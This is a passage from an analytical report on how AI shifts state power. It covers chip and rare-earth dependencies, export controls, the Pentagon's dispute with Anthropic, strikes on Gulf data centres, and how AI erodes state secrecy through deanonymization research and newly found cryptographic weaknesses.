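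### When wealth and AI do not bring influence

Even a state that gained a lasting economic lead might struggle to get its way. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing could gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. Stokes does not assume that AGI would automatically make its owner more powerful. A state could lose influence by frightening other countries. Kritik Bakis suggests that an American monopoly on superintelligence would make many governments uneasy, and that Washington would have to persuade them it would use its position responsibly.

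Chan argues that China's policymakers are less interested in reaching AGI than in using AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research and government. This could be a sensible strategy for a country with fewer chips if the models it can use stay only a few months behind the best. A factory that uses a months-old model every day will gain more from AI than one that has the newest model but hardly uses it. The strategy would look much worse if the leader's AI began to improve itself quickly, because a few months' delay could then leave China with far weaker models.

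## Which dependencies does AI create, and which could it end?

A country's AI depends on mines, factories and data centres in many other countries, some of them run by companies with almost no competitors. A state could therefore have the best models and still lose access to the hardware they run on. AI could also end some older dependencies by helping a state replace imported materials or manage with fewer workers and soldiers.

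### From mines to power stations

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts, especially in the strong magnets inside motors, disk drives and guided missiles. They are not especially rare, but they occur together and are hard to separate. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. It also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, a metal used in radar.

The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of machines that print the finest chip circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses these machines to make roughly 90% of the world's most advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan. It also has a factory in Arizona, but in 2025 AI chips made there still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

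The last column of the table gives rough estimates of how soon a cut-off would hurt.

| What AI needs | Who controls most of it | When a cut-off would start to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Refined rare earths and magnets | China | After weeks or months, when stocks run out |
| Machines for the most advanced chips | ASML and its American, German and Japanese suppliers | After months for spare parts, years for new machines |
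| Advanced processors | TSMC in Taiwan | After a few months, when deliveries stop |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States | After weeks or months, because AI chips cannot ship without it |
| Electricity | Each country's own grid | After hours or days, when backup fuel runs out |
| Rented chips and models | Mostly American companies | At once |

A state that can't buy new chips still has its old ones, so the damage builds up gradually. If its stock would otherwise have doubled every year, after one year it will have half the computing power it expected, and after three years an eighth. A state that rents its chips could lose access to all of them within hours.

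China's strongest position is in electricity. At the end of 2024 it had about 3,350 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with about 1,300 in the United States, and it had added about 430 gigawatts that year. Much of the new capacity is solar, which produces nothing at night. China's lead in electricity generated is smaller, at a little over two to one.

AI chips still use a small part of either country's electricity supply. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the five million chips that Pruet and colleagues attribute to the United States need about 7.5 gigawatts, or less than 1% of American generating capacity. Delivering a gigawatt to one site is much harder, because new power lines and large transformers can take years to put in place.

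### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a country such as Malaysia, because the chips would not enter China. Segal's figure of 15% for China's share of the world's GPU cluster performance does not include chips rented this way.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, a score that combines the chips' speed and precision. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,824,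 so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by spreading its chips across them.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian cloud company therefore has to wait for a licence that an American competitor operating in Malaysia may not need. Although the policy is aimed at China, it could make these five countries more dependent on American companies.

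Enforcement has been weak. The Singapore company Megaspeed rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Singapore has investigated whether the company made false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that the department may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.5 kilowatts each, that would be about a million chips, or a fifth of the American total.

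Even leaky controls have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. It is much harder to say how much the controls contribute to Chinese models being several months behind, since American companies would probably have had more money and chips without them. The controls also guarantee a market for Chinese-made chips, which could eventually end the dependency that makes the controls work.

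### Chinese controls on minerals and AI

China's mineral controls produced results much faster. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. By May, Ford had stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets. In June the two governments agreed that China would approve more exports, and in early July the United States lifted recent restrictions on selling chip-design software to China. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi met late that month, China suspended these controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

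These episodes suggest that the two countries' controls are useful for different purposes. A shortage of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks, so China can use it to bargain in a trade dispute. A shortage of chips takes years to have its full effect, so it is a poor way to win a quick concession but a reasonable way to slow a rival.

A dependency also weakens when a state exploits it. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan. Japan then invested in an Australian mine, built stockpiles and found ways to use less, and its dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. That is still high, so reducing a dependency can be slow even for a rich country with a strong motive.

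In October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI itself. The draft covers 23 technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology already released as open source would be exempt. A ministry in another country that had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model could therefore keep using it, but might not get the next version. The draft is too recent to have had a measurable effect on access to AI.

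### Renting AI from another country

Most governments can't build a frontier model. By Segal's count, the United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. Other countries mostly rent access to models, and in June 2026 many of their developers abruptly lost access to a model they rented.

In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic called the order disproportionate and switched both models off worldwide, including for American customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls, and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. The November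 chip rule removed the export category that the Biden administration had created for the files of advanced models, but the June order shows that Washington can cut off a model without that category.

Segal suggests that technology firms could also, on their own initiative, cut off a weaker state's access to data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. The threat would be most serious for a country that had built a single company's model into its tax office and hospitals.

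Such a country can protect itself by keeping an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model would probably be some months behind the best. Suppose the rented model is worth 100 a year to a government and its own weaker model is worth 80. If losing the rented model without a replacement would do 400 worth of damage, the government should prefer its own model once the chance of a cut-off is above 5% a year. It would often do better to rent the best model and keep the weaker one ready, since the reserve only has to run when needed.

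Full independence is much more expensive. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among the "middle AI powers" that hope to hold a strong position in some part of the supply chain, such as chips, energy or talent. He thinks it is unclear whether they can achieve AI sovereignty. But a country can deter a cut-off without controlling the whole chain. The Netherlands, for example, has no leading AI company, yet other countries would find it hard to replace ASML, the Dutch firm that makes chipmaking machines.

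### Data centres as targets

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 showed how much damage a few drones can do. Drones hit two of Amazon's buildings in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close to one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from putting out the fires (quoted in Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). In April a second group of buildings in Bahrain failed, and Amazon's whole Bahrain region went offline. In September Amazon said that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere.

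Cloud companies protect data by copying it between zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and cooling. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three will fail that year is one in a million. Copying works well against fires and broken cables, but an enemy can attack all three zones in the same week, so failures during a war are not independent. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain was more than its backup arrangements were designed to withstand.

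The commercial damage may outlast the fires. Before the war, the Emirates planned a 5-gigawatt data-centre complex. OpenAI was to be the first tenant and eventually take 20% of the capacity. By September it had still not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal article that BenLurkin (2026) reposted as *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*. The war is an obvious reason for the delay, but there may be others, and OpenAI did not comment. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering putting data centres underground. That would help against drones, but the buildings would still need power lines and cooling equipment above ground.

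These were ordinary cloud facilities, so the attacks are stronger evidence of how vulnerable large data centres are than of AI's military value. A state under attack might be safer if it rented its computing abroad. In February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine changed its law so that it could move government data to foreign clouds. Early in the war, a Russian missile hit one of the government's own data centres. The choice between renting abroad and building at home depends partly on whether a government is more afraid of bombs or of relying on a foreign supplier.

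### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States has most of the world's leading AI companies, but its government depends on them too. Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security work, but its contracts still did not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run lethal autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on a later court opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

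The Pentagon argues that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces may lawfully use a tool they depend on. It also fears that a model with too many restrictions could stop working during an operation. Anthropic replies that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The company also says the Pentagon was punishing it for its public views on AI safety.

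Hegseth had acted under two laws, and each side has won in court on one of them. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing a military operation to fail. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was meant for suppliers that might secretly sabotage a product, not for a contractor that openly enforced its own terms.

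On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a supply chain risk, since the Pentagon knew about the restrictions and could have bought a different model. But the Pentagon's worry about continuity would be reasonable even if Anthropic had acted in good faith. A more direct remedy would be a contract requiring plenty of notice before the company withdraws a model. A presidential memo in June went further and barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves, according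 to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

The dispute also gives a rare measurement of how long it takes to replace an AI supplier. In September, about six months after the removal order, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. So the Pentagon could replace Anthropic, but six months is a long time in a war. It could switch only because competitors had comparable models. If one company gained a long lead, the government would have to accept its terms, force it to change them or use a much worse model.

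Anthropic also depended on the government. It says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In June the government, which had feared that Anthropic might switch off a model, ordered the company to cut off foreign users.

### How Haber–Bosch ended a dependency

Before the First World War, Germany imported much of the nitrogen it needed for fertiliser and explosives. Air is mostly nitrogen, but the nitrogen atoms are bound together so tightly that they rarely react with anything. The largest source of usable nitrogen was saltpetre from the desert of northern Chile, and shipments had to cross an ocean that the British navy controlled.

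In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen by passing them over a catalyst under high pressure:

*N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃*

Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF then spent about four years turning this into an industrial process. They had to find a cheap catalyst and design steel vessels that hot, high-pressure hydrogen would not crack. Their first factory opened in 1913. When war came in 1914, Britain cut off the saltpetre, and in 1915 BASF began converting ammonia on a large scale into nitric acid for explosives. Without this, Germany would probably have run short of ammunition long before 1918.

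Chile was the most obvious loser. Taxes on saltpetre had provided about half of its government's revenue, and its mining towns emptied in the 1920s and 1930s as synthetic nitrogen took over the market. Britain less visibly lost leverage, because its navy could still stop saltpetre shipments but doing so no longer did as much harm. Pruet and colleagues use the case to warn that technological independence can strengthen one country's security while slowly destabilising alliances and the balance of power.

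But the process did not make Germany self-sufficient. The blockade still caused severe food shortages, and the factories needed a great deal of coal to make hydrogen. Germany had replaced an imported material with coal it could mine at home. Whether a substitute improves a country's security depends on what the substitute requires.

### Can AI replace rare earths?

Pruet and colleagues report an active effort to use AI to produce rare earths more efficiently and to find alternatives to them. The alternatives have to meet a difficult standard, because the best neodymium magnets store roughly ten times as much magnetic energy per unit of volume as ordinary ferrite magnets, which contain no rare earths. Much of this advantage comes from the rare-earth atoms, which hold the magnetism in one direction so that heat or an opposing magnetic field can't easily disturb it.

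Researchers have used AI to find promising magnetic materials. In 2024 the British company Materials Nexus announced a magnet without rare earths that it had designed with AI in three months. The following year, Suman Itani and colleagues at the University of New Hampshire used AI to extract data from scientific papers and build a database of more than 67,000 magnetic materials. They identified 25 compounds that nobody had previously recognised as staying magnetic at high temperatures. But a useful magnet must also be strong, hard to demagnetise and cheap to make in thousands of tonnes, and these results are much closer to a laboratory experiment than to mass production.

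A simple calculation shows what faster research could achieve:

*length of shortage = time to replace the material − time the stockpile lasts*

Suppose a country needs three years to discover a substitute for the magnets it imports and two more to build the factories, and its stockpile lasts six months. If its imports were cut off, the shortage would last 4.5 years. If AI made the discovery ten times faster, the shortage would last 1.8 years. If the country also held a two-year stockpile, the shortage would last less than four months. A government can start stockpiling magnets today, and doing so works best in combination with faster discovery.

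Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by redesigning the product. Some electric cars already use motors without permanent magnets, though these motors tend to be heavier or less efficient. AI may help more with such redesigns than with the search for a perfect new material, because engineers can test much of a motor in simulation.

Progress toward ending a dependency could also be dangerous for a while. If China expected its customers to have good substitutes in five years, it would have a reason to use its control of rare earths before then. The United States would likewise have a reason to use its chip controls sooner if Chinese chips were catching up.

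### Needing fewer people

Population has been a source of power because people work, pay taxes and fight. AI might make all three less important. Suppose one country has 100 million workers and another has 10 million. If AI gives each of them the equivalent of 200 million extra workers, the totals become 300 million and 210 million, and the larger country's advantage shrinks from 10 times to about 1.4 times. If the smaller country could afford twice as much AI labour as the larger one, it would have the bigger total. Rich countries with small or ageing populations, such as Singapore and Japan, would gain the most relative to populous ones.

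This assumes that AI can replace workers completely. If every ten AI workers needed one human supervisor, the larger country could use a billion AI workers and the smaller one only 100 million, so the larger country would still have a tenfold advantage. Current evidence is closer to the second case. At Google DeepMind, for example, most code changes still need a person's help.

Armies also still need people. Ukraine makes drones by the million, and they have let it defend its front with fewer troops than it would otherwise need. But it still needs soldiers to hold ground, and in 2024 it lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 because it was short of them.

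Taxes could become a problem sooner. More than 80% of the US federal government's revenue comes from income and payroll taxes on individuals, most of it from wages. If AI companies earned much of what workers earn now, the government would have to tax those companies instead. It would then depend on a few firms for tax revenue as well as AI models. In a small country's case, those firms might pay their taxes elsewhere.

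In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine worry about the political effects of AI replacing human labour, which they compare with the effects of oil. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its people's education and opinions because it doesn't need their work, and a government that lived on AI revenue could do the same. Norway, the usual counterexample, has plenty of oil and is among the world's most democratic countries, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Its example is therefore most reassuring for countries that have strong institutions before AI replaces much of their labour.

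Soldiers also have influence because they can refuse orders, a risk that leaders with an army of obedient machines would not face. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

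## Can states still keep secrets?

Governments keep secrets for very different lengths of time. According to Pruet and colleagues, the United States protects some information only briefly, some for 50 or 75 years, and the designs of weapons of mass destruction indefinitely. AI could shorten these periods by helping a rival work out a secret without stealing it, or break the encryption that protects it.

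### Social and technological secrets

Pruet and colleagues distinguish between social and technological secrets. A social secret is a fact about people, such as what ministers said in a meeting about a war. It stays secret until someone leaks, overhears or guesses it. A technological secret is a fact about nature or mathematics, such as an algorithm or a trick of weapon design, and anyone clever enough can rediscover it.

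GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, lost a technological secret in this way. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, often by courier. In 1973 a GCHQ mathematician, Clifford Cocks, found a way to avoid this. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result. Anyone can use the published number to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it, and working them out from the published number is extremely hard. GCHQ kept Cocks's work secret until 1997, but in 1977 three researchers at MIT independently found essentially the same method and published it as RSA, which later protected much of the internet.

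Nuclear weapon designs have also proved hard to keep secret. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three years. But to build a bomb, a country also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is much harder to get than a design.

Generals can change a war plan if they suspect the enemy has guessed it, but no one can change a mathematical fact. The first discoverer may also never learn that someone else has found the same fact, since rediscovery leaves no evidence of a break-in or theft.

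### Working out a secret from public facts

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He concluded from the pattern of missing articles, rather than from any single one, that the work had become secret, and he urged Stalin to start a bomb programme.

Harmless facts can narrow a search very quickly. Suppose an intelligence service is looking for a secret missile factory among 10,000 industrial sites. One site in 20 has a large enough power supply, one in 25 has advertised for propellant chemists, and one in 20 has put up new security fences. If these features are independent, the number of ordinary sites that match all three by chance is about

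*10,000 ÷ (20 × 25 × 20) = 1*

The service is left with the factory and roughly one other site. A human analyst who spent an hour on each site would need about five years to check every candidate site. Ten thousand AI agents, as many as OpenAI ran at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, could check one site each.

The method fails if a clue is wrong. If each clue has a 10% chance of wrongly ruling out the factory, the factory passes all three checks only 73% of the time. The owner can also plant false clues, for instance by advertising for chemists somewhere else.

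American rules already let officials classify a collection of facts even if each fact is harmless on its own. But officials can't withdraw what other people have published. In January 2018, a public map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan because soldiers had recorded their runs there.

Researchers have measured how well AI can draw such inferences. Weidi Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, gave OpenAI's o3 model 50 photographs of people in everyday surroundings. The model located 60% of the photographs to within a mile, using clues such as street layouts and front gardens. Tianshi Li (2026) tested models with web search on interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The models linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, and so to their likely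 authors.

The largest of these experiments comes from *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, by Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2026). In one test, they used AI to match accounts on the discussion site Hacker News with profiles on LinkedIn. In the most successful setting, the AI identified 68% of the people, and nine out of ten of its matches were right. The best older method identified almost nobody at that accuracy. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their two accounts, so the researchers removed the links before the test and used them to check the matches. People trying to hide would probably have revealed less. On the other hand, all three experiments used models much weaker than the best ones of December 2026.

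Accuracy of this kind is good enough for deciding whom to watch, but not for choosing bombing targets. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security advisor, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could find American forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations".

Pruet and colleagues suggest that, in the extreme case, AI might roughly reconstruct what leaders said in private without any spying. This is much less plausible than finding a base, which has one location that further clues can confirm. A cabinet may be evenly divided, or change its mind the next morning, so even an excellent guess about its decision would often be wrong.

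### The published attack on lattices

Most encryption on the internet relies on RSA or on elliptic-curve cryptography, which does arithmetic with points on a curve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer break both. Nobody has built a large enough one, but NIST, the US standards agency, has approved replacements called post-quantum cryptography. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Their security depends on how hard it is to find the grid point closest to a given position.

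By the summer of 2026, AI had begun to produce new attacks on encryption. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme for digital signatures. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the HAWK attack was easy to check because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover keys within hours.

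On 30 November Anthropic published several results on lattices. The most prominent was a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices, the type that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. It matters because the work required grows slowly as the lattice gets bigger. If the work of breaking a code grows as 2ⁿ, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 2²⁵⁶. If it grows as *n* to the power log₂ *n*, a simplified version of what Anthropic found, the same doubling multiplies it by only 2¹⁷, or about 131,000.

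Even with slow growth, the attack needs an enormous amount of computation. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of outside cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Earlier attacks need far less work but are still well beyond practical reach. The slower growth also doesn't apply directly to the standards, because they keep *n* at 256 and add components to increase security. Anthropic's other results were good news for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may have fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit.

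CIRG expects the attack to improve, but recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic said that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

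### The unpublished weaknesses in encryption now in use

Governments were more worried about a separate set of discoveries. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, said in a joint statement with two other government cybersecurity offices that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the same day the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). Eight technology companies backed the American guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

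Anthropic (2026) gave a few more details three days later in a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses "have always existed", do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They are also bringing forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

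| | Published lattice papers | Unpublished weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | Some structured lattices | Some cryptography now in use |
| Does an attack need a quantum computer? | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Threat in December 2026 | Not practical against NIST's standards | Not immediate, according to both companies and the US government |

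Outsiders immediately began trying to work out which algorithms the companies meant. The NSA had told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, without saying that anyone had broken them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods the guidance singled out and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier said that a reliable source had told him a widely used curve of this size was "broken", but he noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Neither company has confirmed any of this. If Valsorda is right, the NSA revealed part of the secret by trying to protect the public.

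The discoveries may not stay exclusive for long. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third laboratory could probably find them too. If Chinese laboratories are about seven months behind, they might have models that can do so by the middle of 2027, about when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish switching. The announcement may also encourage rivals to search, much as rumours of others' success encouraged OpenAI to try Navier–Stokes.

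### Should the research pause?

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, with any further work going to a small team that coordinates with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Three days later Reuters reported that Anthropic had been holding back such work since October and that Google had almost stopped its own in November. The NSA had also proposed security clearances for researchers, limits on what commercial AI users could do, and a first look at important findings (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). Axios promoted its article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) with a comparison to "a secret regulatory regime". On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a pause and said it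 was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

With a pause, fewer people would know about the weaknesses while organisations replaced their encryption. But it would not bind laboratories in other countries, as Anthropic and OpenAI point out. Generous and colleagues argue that other countries would keep such a breakthrough secret, so silence from abroad should not reassure anyone. They also believe a government can't know what a very large group of AI agents could discover without running such a group itself. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, wrote in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is already changing its encryption and can still choose what to adopt.

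Withholding the methods for some months therefore seems sensible. Stopping the search for weaknesses is harder to justify, because a weakness that only a foreign intelligence service knows about is worse than one that Anthropic finds and reports.

Soghoian also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and was using them. Only people with access to classified information would know whether this is true. If so, the agency lost a source of intelligence when the companies discovered the weaknesses, while everyone else became safer.

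### Intercepting now, decrypting later

A state can store encrypted messages that it can't read and wait for a way to break them. The NSA says that adversaries are already doing this. The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple rule for deciding whether data are at risk:

*years the data must stay secret + years needed to change the encryption > years until someone can break it*

Suppose a government has data that must stay secret for 25 years, needs 8 years to change its encryption, and expects a rival to break the old encryption in 15 years. The last message sent with the old encryption goes out in year 8 and must stay secret until year 33, but the rival can read it from year 15, which leaves it exposed for 18 years.

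| Years the data must stay secret | Years to change the encryption | Years until someone can break it | Exposure of the last message sent the old way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 15 | 18 years |
| 25 | 2 | 15 | 12 years |
| 25 | 8 | 3 | All 25 years |
| 5 | 8 | 15 | None |

Replacing the encryption faster helps, but it can't protect messages that a rival has already collected. Even if this government replaced all its encryption today, a message it sent yesterday would be exposed for the last 10 of the 25 years it must stay secret. The government could only limit the damage by changing what the message describes, for example by moving a base.

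Eight years is a plausible estimate for changing encryption. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish the change, though they must protect the keys of their most important systems by 2030 and their digital signatures by 2031. Signatures can wait slightly longer because storing them doesn't help an attacker in the same way. Someone who learns to forge them in 2032 can't give a false order in 2027.

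AI mainly changes the last number in the rule. Planners used to estimate it from the progress of quantum computers, which take many years to build, so governments had time to prepare. NIST announced its search for replacements in 2015, 21 years after Shor's discovery, and approved the first standards in 2024. A mathematical attack that runs on ordinary computers might come without warning. If the 15 years became three, even data that must stay secret only briefly would be at risk.

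Soghoian warns that rushing the replacement could also disrupt important systems, and cites a recent failure at the US aviation regulator as an example of the disruption network changes can cause. A government should probably start with systems holding data that must stay secret for decades, such as the names of agents, and deal later with systems whose data lose their value within days.

### Who gains when secrecy weakens?

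The country with the best AI and the most computing power gains first. It can find a weakness, protect its own systems and read everyone else's messages until they catch up. It gains most if it already has a large archive of intercepted messages, as the biggest intelligence services probably do.

Countries that are behind gain more over time, because the leader has more technological secrets to lose. If a state has spent decades learning how to make a submarine quiet, a rival with good AI could rediscover some of its tricks in months. The rival would still need shipyards and skilled workers to use them.

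Closed countries have an advantage when AI works from public data. Americans publish job adverts, budgets, court records and holiday photographs, all of which a foreign intelligence service can search. China publishes less and censors more, so American analysts get less from the same AI. But the Chinese government collects enormous amounts of data about its own people, and anyone who broke into those databases could learn a great deal.

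### Why exposure can calm or frighten a rival

The satellite photographs that calmed American officials in 1961 also meant that Soviet leaders could no longer rely on American overestimates to deter an attack. That October, the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear in a speech that the United States knew it was far ahead. Many historians think losing this deterrent contributed to the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba the following year.

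The effect of losing secrecy depends partly on what the rival learns. If a country has 50 nuclear missiles, showing that it has 50 may calm a neighbour who feared 500. Revealing where all 50 are would make them easier to destroy, and their owner might feel pressure to use them early in a crisis. To limit this risk, arms control treaties often let inspectors count weapons without tracking them all the time.

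The suspicion that a rival has broken its codes can frighten a state even if the suspicion is wrong. China's national encryption standard, SM2, also uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda's guess about the unpublished attack is correct, Chinese officials have to wonder whether the attack works on SM2 and whether the NSA is already reading their messages. In a crisis, they might stop using channels they no longer trust, which would make it harder to control their own forces or talk to Washington.

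### What still protects secrets

Post-quantum cryptography is the obvious replacement for older encryption, but the lattice papers are a good reason not to rely on one kind of mathematics. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of two schemes within 25 years, the chance of breaking both is 1%. The real chance is probably higher, because an AI system able to break one may well be able to break the other.

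States can encrypt their most important messages with a one-time pad, a list of random numbers as long as the message, which sender and receiver share in advance and use only once. No amount of intelligence can break this method, because without the pad every possible message of that length is equally likely. The original hotline between Washington and Moscow used one-time pads. They would be impractical for ordinary internet traffic because someone has to deliver them by hand.

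Better habits can protect social secrets. Leaders can discuss the most sensitive plans in person, tell fewer people, and delay the final decision. Armed forces can vary their routines and plant false clues to make public data less useful. All of this takes time and coordination, and an army that hides its plans too well may confuse its own units.

Governments can also rely less on secrets that rivals might rediscover. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Mobile missile launchers come fairly close to this standard, because an enemy who knows how they work must still find each one. A radar jammer that depends on a single trick falls short, because it may stop working once the enemy discovers the trick.

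## Does AI give governments a truer picture of the world?

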